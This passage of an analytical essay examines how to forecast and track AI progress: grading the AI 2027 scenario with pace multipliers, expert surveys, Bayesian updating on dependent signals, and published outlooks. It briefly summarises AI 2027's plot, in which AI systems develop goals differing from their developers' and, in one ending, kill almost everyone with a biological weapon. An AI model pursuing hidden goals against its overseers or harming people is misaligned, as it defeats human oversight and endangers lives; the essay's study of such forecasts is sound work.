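He concluded that the singularity was not near, since even the two rising shares would take many decades to reach the necessary levels. Under the formula, if σ is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, capital's share would take 94 years to rise from 40% to 80%. But the time required depends heavily on the assumptions. If effective capital per worker grew by 50% a year, the same rise would take 22 years, and if σ were also 3, it would take less than seven.

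Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, so somebody should run the tests again. The boom in data centres would probably strengthen the result for information capital, and the fall in labour's share of income would probably strengthen the one for capital's share. Productivity growth of 2.1% is not an acceleration, so that test would still fail. The overall result would be much the same as before, with two passes and several failures, which is some evidence that a singularity has not already begun.

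The tests would be weaker evidence about the next ten years, because they estimate how well past technology replaced labour (σ). An AI system that can do a whole job may replace a worker far more easily than a spreadsheet could, and σ could rise before any of the shares had moved much. The wage test is also open to dispute, because wages grow faster as a singularity approaches in Nordhaus's model but collapse shortly before AI can do all human work in the model Korinek uses. Falling wages would therefore be evidence against rapid change in the first model and for it in the second.

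### What the IMF exercise suggests monitoring

The IMF held its scenario exercise at a workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025, with about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts. Both scenarios assume that AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, job protection, public hostility and infrastructure shortages slow AI's spread. In "runaway diffusion", firms adopt it quickly in nearly every industry and people become optional in many jobs. Because AI capability is the same in both scenarios, no benchmark could show which one was unfolding.

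Participants wanted governments to track the spread of AI, its concentration in particular industries and workers' exposure to it, across countries and in near real time. Barhoumi and colleagues list the main gaps in the data as AI-related investment, prices, occupational exposure, adoption and usage. They warn against relying on overall productivity growth, which can hide job losses, market power and financial strain. They also want better data on how much banks and other lenders have at stake in AI.

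They also think that exposure scores for whole occupations are too crude, and use work by the economists Autor and Thompson to explain why. Satellite navigation automated the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software automated a routine part of editing, which left fewer but more skilled and better-paid jobs. Employment figures alone would therefore show harm only in editing, and wage figures alone would show it only in taxi driving. The Stanford data show falling employment with flat base pay, which matches neither case exactly.

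The note gives no thresholds at which these measures would favour one scenario over the other, so a finance ministry would have to set its own. The clearest signs to use come from the scenario descriptions. Rapid job losses in several industries at once, including ones that need robots, would favour runaway diffusion, while a collapse in AI investment in 2027 as capability kept improving would favour the baseline.

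## Grading a written scenario against events

A ministry that has to set its own thresholds can learn from scenarios that attach dates and numbers to their claims. The most thoroughly graded is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had written an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the 2021 scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years, but Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, so this is not a neutral judgment.

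The 2025 scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026 its AI systems get steadily better at coding and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they almost fully automate coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. During the rest of 2027 the systems improve their successors until these far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task, which the authors call superintelligence. Staff find signs that the systems' goals differ from theirs, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and builds AI that does what people intend.

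The scenario's dates were never the whole team's best guess. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later and Lifland's was around 2031, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

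### From a dated path to a pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps. Write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then make the rest of the path correspondingly faster or slower. The third step produces a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described:

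pace = time the scenario allowed / time events actually took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two or three. The authors scored this as 0.44 times the scenario's pace.

The multiplier then gives new dates for everything that has not happened yet:

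new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario starts in April 2025. Its takeoff begins with coding automation at the start of 2027 and ends with superintelligence at the end of that year. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years before coding automation become 2.7, which moves it to late 2027. The 2.75 years before superintelligence become 4.2, which moves it to mid-2029.

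### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with that year's events and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, with wide variation between measures.

| Measure | Scenario | Events in 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A rising curve | Rose quickly | 1.04 or 0.66 |
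| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly close to 1 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from April | About the scenario's starting level | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench figure is the share of the predicted gain that occurred, which equals the pace if the scenario's scores rise in a straight line. The revenue figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

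The compute result is less certain than it looks. In the scenario, the leading public model of late 2025 took 10²⁷ operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were extremely uncertain. Jared Kaplan later said that outsiders typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, which suggests that such guesses can be badly wrong.

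Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these were easy to get right. They admit, for example, that the scenario's account of how companies train models was already true when they published it. The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the actual lead among the top US companies was between zero and two months.

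### The same scores, read differently

On SWE-bench Verified, the official grading starts from 72%, so the scenario predicted a gain of 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score by the deadline, 2.5 points above the start, which is 0.19 of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) and the discussion below it contain other scores a grader could have chosen. Some come from letting a model attempt each problem many times in parallel and having a program pick the best answer.

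| Starting score, spring 2025 | Score in August 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the official grading | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 65.4%, the best on the public leaderboard | 74.5% | 0.46 |
| 70.3%, with parallel attempts | 80%, with parallel attempts | 0.66 |

The last row at least counts attempts the same way for both scores it compares, but parallel attempts use more compute, and one reader doubted that they should count at all. The prediction failed whichever row is right, because the best score at the end of the year was only 81%.

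How late the prediction looks also depends on whether one measures the delay in time or compares rates of progress. In late September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with parallel attempts, and *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario was late "by weeks, not months". A reader replied that scores had risen by 12 points in six months, compared with the scenario's 15 points in five months, which is a third slower. Both descriptions are accurate, but the comparison of rates is more useful for judging later dates, because a month is a large error in a prediction that covers only five months.

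The scenario's forecast for OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, is even harder to grade. It predicted that AI would score 65% by August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in September and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% in early October, but both scores are from a revised version of the test. The revision lowered the score of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31% and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 28% to 36%, so there is no simple way to convert new scores into old ones.

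### Slower, or only later?

The time-horizon pace depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's results were moving at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the team's April 2025 model, in which AI surpasses human coders in March 2027. They were moving at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team published at the time, which contained an error. The published curve is fairer for judging how well the team forecast, since readers saw it and the team could not change it afterward. The corrected curve is more useful for predicting what comes next.

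Uplift is harder to grade because the measured pace depends on which starting value is used. The scenario came out before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the team later decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.15 to 1.35 during 2025, while actual uplift rose from 1.00 to 1.18. Measured from the scenario's starting value, uplift rose by 0.03 of a predicted 0.20, a pace of 0.15. Measured from the actual starting value, it rose by 0.18, a pace of 0.9.

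According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, uplift at the end of 2025 was about where they had originally thought it was that April. If the predicted curve has the right slope but runs nine months late, coding automation moves from January to October 2027. If uplift grows at 0.17 of the predicted pace, the same formula puts coding automation in 2035. A pace multiplier treats a late start as slow growth, so it exaggerates the delay whenever the main error was in the starting value.

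### How the average moves the dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category, then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on pace. They prefer categories because their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and capability can be tracked directly. That is a good reason, but readers who learn the weights and the results at the same time cannot tell how much the results influenced the choice of weights.

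The table applies the date formula to several of these figures.

| Pace | Source | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | February's overall figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

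The choice of average alone shifts the projected date of coding automation by 11 months and that of superintelligence by 17. A team using this method should therefore publish its weights, starting values and data sources with the scenario.

### The August 2026 grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% to project coding automation in mid-2027. In late November, it was still the latest grading on the website of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

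Some of the change reflects events. By the spring, revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland judged that valuations, which had scored 0.44 in February, were about on trend. A measure of pace that can more than double in a few months is a weak basis for moving a date by a year.

Lifland and colleagues also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out a prediction about Chinese compute because they had too little data, and split uplift into public and internal figures. Removing SWE-bench, which had a very low score, would raise the average, but removing compute predictions that were mostly on pace would tend to lower it, so the net effect is unclear. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is improving now, but it would be a poor way to judge the forecasters,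 because a failed prediction would eventually disappear from their record.

The largest error in August was in the prediction of how many Americans would name AI as a major concern. The survey result had not changed, and Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A commenter on their post objected that this impression came from the people they happened to meet. Kokotajlo agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the chosen measure over the team's impressions. He also thought the team perhaps should have excluded the category, because public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster, and noted that excluding it would have made the projected dates earlier. The argument for exclusion is sound, but it would have been more convincing if made before the results were known.

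Graders have even more discretion when their verdicts aren't numerical. The scenario has Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's best in mid-2026. One version of the August post puts the actual gap at seven months and another puts it at four, yet both rate the prediction as basically right. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects and prioritizing compute acquisition by then, which the post counts as a miss.

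### What to compare 65% with

The authors mostly expected a pace below 1, so such a result is not necessarily a failure. Lifland's median date for AI that surpasses human coders was 2030. If progress were slower than the scenario by a constant factor, that date would imply a pace of about a third. A pace of 65% was therefore faster than his forecast implied, unless he expected most of the delay to come after 2025.

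Detailed scenarios also tend to predict events too early because the most likely duration of a step is often shorter than the average. A step can take much longer than expected but only a little less time, since its duration can't be negative. Suppose a path has three steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each step will describe an 18-month path. The average is 3 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 18) = about 32 months, and the chance that all three steps take 6 months is only 22%. Lifland says the team did not choose the most likely event at every point, since that would have produced a story with too few surprises. This probably reduced the problem but did not remove it.

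### From early pace to late events

Stretching the scenario's whole timeline assumes that the same factors will set the pace of progress in 2027 as in 2025. For that to hold, compute and research staff must keep growing as the scenario describes, a given increase in them must keep producing the same improvement, and AI's contribution to research must affect later progress as predicted.

The authors doubt the first condition. They expect growth in compute and staff to slow, because recent rates of investment and hiring cannot continue for long. Allowing for this slowdown moved their February projection of takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time also spaced the milestones differently from the stretched path, with coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence only about a year later. If he was right, no single multiplier could fit both parts of the scenario.

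Lifland gave Filan the best argument for treating early progress as some evidence about the speed of takeoff. Nobody knows how much compute and algorithmic progress each further gain in capability will require. If coding automation comes early, it must have required less of both than many people expected, and the remaining steps to superintelligence will probably require less too, which would make takeoff faster.

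The scenario's main claim is that AI will speed up its own development, and events in 2025 barely test it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better software accounts for half of AI progress and that AI makes software research 20% faster in 2025. Total progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1 times as fast as without AI's help. A 10% difference is far too small to detect with a grading whose averages range from 58% to 84%. In early 2027 of the scenario, AI triples the speed of research on algorithms. If software still accounts for half of progress, total progress would be twice as fast as without AI's help, which would be hard to miss.

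A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected much the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027. He disagreed only from the point where OpenBrain's AI can do research without human help, though that help is still useful. A good match in 2025 therefore barely favours the scenario over his view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the two views before AI reaches human level in most work, but he thinks it will have to be interpreted carefully.

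Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded in February that even the end of 2026 would probably be too early to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Part of the difficulty is that METR's tasks are too short to confirm the time horizons their models implied. For the end of 2026, their original model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, and a version of their newer model implied about a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to testing the main claim than any benchmark in the grading, because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. However, its estimate of a doubling is not directly comparable with the scenario's uplift of 1.9 for the end of 2026, because METR compared progress with an earlier period in which AI already helped, while the scenario compares software research with and without AI.

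The authors have given the grading little weight in their own forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed it among several reasons for expecting coding automation sooner, behind faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding tools. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast by one month because of the grading.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

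The February grading compares events with one predicted path. Events in 2025 look different when compared with the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of that year, in a survey analysed by Epoch AI. Most participants were fairly new to AI work, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column gives the actual rise as a share of the median predicted rise, as in the SWE-bench calculation.

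| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
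| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The median of the last column is 1.06, so progress in 2025 was about on schedule by these forecasters' predictions and a third behind schedule by those of *AI 2027*. SWE-bench scores fell short of both sets of predictions, and public concern in the survey rose much less than forecast, as it did in the August grading of the scenario. A disappointing score on one benchmark was therefore a weak indicator of AI progress in general.

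Outdated starting values caused problems here too. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The revenue question relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the miss.

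The survey let forecasters give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. The forecasters were much too confident about revenue, and a single pace multiplier would not show that overconfidence. The question of whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion became impossible to grade because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework.

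People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted scores on the AI benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One year of benchmark scores could not show which group was right about the longer term.

### Stating in advance what would reverse a verdict

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Most of its claims are broader than those of *AI 2027*, so graders have to give verdicts on them instead of calculating how fast events are moving relative to the predictions. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left two ungraded because their dates were too far off. Investment was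 ahead of the essay's projections. The open predictions were that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and that there would be a formal US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028.

The scorecard rates one prediction wrong: that open models would fade and secret methods would give the United States a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, open Chinese models were roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay closed, he was right. The scorecard uses the broader reading, which it attributes to a careful reader in 2024, because the essay's case for guarding AI companies' secrets depends on it.

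Even forecasters grading their own predictions can find the wording unclear. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer, the forecaster decided that AI had clearly proved this wrong, but found the case more ambiguous on closer examination.

The scorecard's most useful feature is that it states what would change its verdicts. The grader would reopen the verdict on open models if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This criterion came two years after the essay, so it cannot remove hindsight from the original verdict, but it does stop the grader from moving the threshold later. In August 2026, the two versions of Lifland and colleagues' post put Chinese models four and seven months behind, far short of the threshold.

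## Revising probabilities as signs arrive

A threshold such as the scorecard's 18 months fixes in advance how one piece of evidence will affect one verdict. Tracking several scenarios is harder because dozens of signs arrive together and many have the same cause, so a forecaster can easily count one development several times and become much too confident.

### Five signs with one cause

Suppose an analyst gives acceleration a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. Five signs then appear, each three times as probable under acceleration as under the alternative. If the signs are independent within each scenario, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds become 0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75, a probability of about 98%. If all five repeat the same fact, only one counts, and the odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

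Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose the five signs are all imperfect clues to one hidden fact, such as whether AI now does most of the research at a leading company. The fact has an 85% chance of being true under acceleration and a 20% chance otherwise. Each sign appears 90% of the time if the fact is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A single sign then has the same ratio as before:

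(0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.78 / 0.26 = 3

| Signs seen | Independent signs | Clues to one hidden fact | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 98% | 52% | 43% |

In the third column, each extra sign only makes the analyst more certain of the hidden fact. Even complete certainty would give a ratio of 0.85 / 0.2 = 4.25, so no number of extra signs can raise the probability above 52%.

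A missing sign also matters less when the signs are dependent. If one of the five does not appear, the probability falls from 98% to 86% when the signs are independent, but only from 52% to 51% when they are clues to the same fact.

### Grouping signs by cause

An analyst can avoid most of this double counting by sorting the signs according to what would produce them, before weighing any.

| Common cause | Signs it would produce together | A sign that would add more |
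|---|---|---|
| Investors are enthusiastic about AI | Capital spending, chip orders, bond issues, share prices | Revenue from customers |
| A company releases a much better model | Higher scores on coding, mathematics and computer-use tests | Results on private tasks or in ordinary firms |
| AI company staff expect rapid progress | Executives' predictions, staff polls, forecasts by people they talk to | An outside measurement of the pace of research |
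| Large firms hire fewer beginners | Fewer job advertisements, fewer young people on payrolls | Dismissals of experienced workers |

The strongest sign in each group gets its full ratio. For every other sign in the group, the analyst asks how much more probable it is under acceleration, *given the signs already counted*:

ratio for both signs = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

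In the example of the hidden fact, someone who has seen one sign should give a second sign a probability of 88% under acceleration and 65% otherwise. The second sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 instead of 3.

Signs in different groups can still be related, since enthusiastic investors pay for the compute that produces better models. They can also share an error. Many forecasts of AI progress use METR's time horizons, so a mistake in METR's human completion times would affect all of those forecasts.

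Real forecasts show how much dependence can matter. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that later occurred.

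| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results depend on language models improving faster than either group expected, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to the 2 to 4 of a single result. The experts' advantage may also exist because specialists expect rapid progress in their own field. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity too, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast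 for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

### Leaving room for none of the scenarios

Bayes' rule multiplies a scenario's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a scenario that starts at zero stays at zero. If an analyst divides 100% among the scenarios on a list, every other scenario starts at zero, and updating can never show that the list is incomplete.

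Suppose an analyst gives Stall 19%, Continue 47.5% and Accelerate 28.5%, and reserves 5% for "none of these". Governments then jointly halt the largest training runs after an accident. The analyst had given this only a 1% chance under Stall and 2% under Continue and Accelerate, and now gives it a 20% chance under "none of these". Multiplying each scenario's probability by the chance of a halt under it gives 0.0019, 0.0095, 0.0057 and 0.01, so "none of these" rises from 5% to 37%. Without the reserve, the analyst would now put Continue at 56% and might not notice a problem with the set of scenarios.

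The 20% has to be a guess. A practical approach is to give the remainder the same modest chance of producing any surprising event. Its probability then changes little with ordinary news and grows when something happens that every scenario made improbable. The amount reserved should depend on past surprises. For example, forecasters' ranges for AI companies' revenue in 2025 were much too narrow, which suggests that reserving 1% would be overconfident.

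Once the remainder grows large, the team needs to write a new scenario, whose probability should come mainly from the remainder. Because the scenario is written to fit the events that inspired it, those events cannot also count as fresh evidence for it.

Asking which scenario is *closest* to events is different from asking how probable each scenario is, but people easily confuse the two. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys, asked experts what share of the panel would choose a rapid-progress scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario,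 the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

### When the world changes course

Ordinary updating assumes that one scenario is true throughout, but AI progress could continue steadily for two years and then accelerate. An analyst who has become almost certain of steady progress will then be slow to notice the change, because evidence from the earlier period outweighs the new evidence.

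The remedy is to allow for a change of course before each update. If p is the probability that AI is now accelerating, and there is a 5% chance each quarter that steady progress gives way to acceleration, then before looking at the new evidence:

new p = p + (1 − p) × 0.05

Suppose p starts at 1%, and each of the next four quarters brings a new, independent sign with a ratio of 3.

| Quarter | Assuming no change of course | Allowing for one |
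|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 43% |
| 3 | 21% | 72% |
| 4 | 45% | 89% |

The drawback is more false alarms. A single misleading sign raises this analyst's estimate from 1% to 16%, although an equally strong sign in the opposite direction a quarter later lowers it to 8%.

It also helps to keep two sets of probabilities, one for the current pace of progress and another for the whole period. A fast year should strongly affect the first but have less effect on the second, because a plateau could still follow.

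### The appliedAI Institute's outlook

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) is one of the few public systems that list both their signals and their probabilities. The institute, a German organisation that helps companies and governments adopt AI, describes three projections for the next 36 months: Plateau (5%), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated Pace (45%). The projections differ only in how fast AI capability improves.

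The institute follows 21 signals, grouped under four drivers of progress: new architectures and training methods, AI agents' ability to work alone, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics. AI tools collect the readings, and the institute's staff review them. Certain events, such as the commercial deployment of 50,000 humanoid robots, trigger a review of the evidence within two weeks. If a probability then changes by more than five percentage points, the institute promises to publish an explanation.

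The full version of the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, with evidence from February 2026, explains how the signals become probabilities. The institute uses "structured judgment" rather than a formula, so readers have no rule for how a new reading should change the 45%. It weights the four drivers roughly equally but regards research automation as the "swing factor" between Continued and Accelerated Pace.

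Most of the readings are evidence against Plateau but don't distinguish between Continued and Accelerated Pace. The page labels growth in compute a "Strong P2-P3 signal", meaning that it supports both of these faster projections, and treats progress in agents and robotics the same way. If someone gave each projection a one-in-three chance, then saw evidence nine times as probable under either faster projection as under Plateau, their revised probabilities would be 5% for Plateau and 47% for each of the others. These are very close to the published figures. The signals may therefore have done little to separate the two faster projections, which share 95% of the probability.

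Some thresholds also conflict. The Continued Pace scenario includes 50,000 humanoid robots deployed a year by 2028, but the same number is a trigger for raising the probability of Accelerated Pace. The Accelerated Pace scenario includes a score above 95% on SWE-bench, but elsewhere a score above 90% counts as evidence for it.

The outlook also counts some evidence more than once. SWE-bench appears under both agents and research automation, with the same score of 79.2%. Anthropic's statement that AI writes about 90% of its code supports the low probability of Plateau, the high probability of Accelerated Pace, and the claim that the drivers reinforce one another.

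Several readings were already old at the last update and expert review, on 6 August 2026. The SWE-bench score is Claude Opus 4.5's from early 2026, although METR had measured the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview in May. The compute entry gives over $600 billion of investment in 2026 in one place and a projection of more than $350 billion in another. The August probabilities were the same as those in the study that used February's evidence.

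One trigger seems to have been met from the start. The study says that reports of mostly AI-written code from several companies should raise the probability of Accelerated Pace, and the web page already notes such reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute may have already counted these reports in its 45% estimate, but then they should no longer be listed as a trigger. Another trigger includes a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure.

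The 5% probability for Plateau rests partly on the argument that all four drivers would have to stall at once. If each had an independent 30% chance of stalling, the chance that all four would stall is under 1%. If a single cause, such as a collapse in investment, would stall them all, the chance could be as high as 30%. The institute recognises that the drivers affect one another and that an outside shock could cause a plateau, but it says current investment ensures continued progress. The 5% estimate therefore depends on that investment continuing.

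The institute assigns no probability to "none of these". It calls its projections exhaustive because one of them will describe events most closely. But if software accelerated while robots stalled, someone would have to decide which projection was closest, and the institute gives no rule for this.

The institute stops its projections at 36 months because the interactions between capability, investment and institutions become too hard to disentangle after that. It defines the projections by speed of progress alone because it treats adoption and policy as responses to progress. It leaves compute out of the drivers because data centres take two to four years to build, so earlier decisions affect all three projections similarly. That is a good argument, but it is also a reason not to treat compute as a strong signal. The institute offers the probabilities as an aid to decisions and says the near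 tie reflects real uncertainty about whether AI's contributions to AI research will compound.

The weak separation between Continued and Accelerated Pace is a limited problem for many users, because only five of the 33 measures the web page lists for governments and other organisations depend on telling the two apart. Of the other 28, twenty are worthwhile under any projection and eight under both of the faster ones. The five include emergency tax measures and plans for rapid job losses, where a mistake could be expensive.

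The institute could make the system much easier to test by also recording, for each signal, how probable the reading was under Continued Pace and under Accelerated Pace. The outside expert panel it plans could supply these numbers independently. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is directly relevant to the swing factor, so the next update should show how the institute responds to strong new evidence.

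### How far people move

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could bring two groups who disagreed about AI closer to agreement. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

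| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the worried group's probability and the sceptics' shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The worried group's odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said their changes had little to do with the arguments they heard.

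Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason, since both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. However, one reader of the institute's account noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The worried group had put that claim first in its own summary.

Events before 2030 would not settle much of the disagreement either. The institute expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. It did not ask how the questions were related, so it could not say how participants would respond to several answers together. Answers to five such questions might close roughly a fifth of the gap if the questions were independent, but little more than 5% if they all depended on the same facts.

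The two groups disagreed mainly about a later period. Both thought that AI that outperforms people in most economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar probabilities of 40% and 30% to some severe harm from AI.

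If participants already knew most of the arguments, hearing them again gave them little new evidence, so their small changes of mind don't necessarily show a failure to update. A more worrying finding is that both groups considered it highly informative whether their peers would change their minds. A colleague's change of mind can reveal something new, but if twenty people react to one event and then to one another's reactions, they can count the same event many times.

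The tournament results give little help in deciding which group to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who did better on the 38 of 172 questions settled by mid-2025 held no consistently different views on long-term risk. Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

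LEAP repeats some questions, so it can measure changes of mind more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat, nine months after the original survey. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

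| | Summer 2025 | April and May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. These groups were responding to nine months of events, whereas the 2023 participants had mostly each other's arguments. The two studies are therefore consistent with the idea that new events change minds more than debate does. The questions were very different, though, and people who agree about AI's importance may still disagree about its danger.

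Individual estimates also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the spread in the experts' combined forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed.

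### Too little, too much or in one direction

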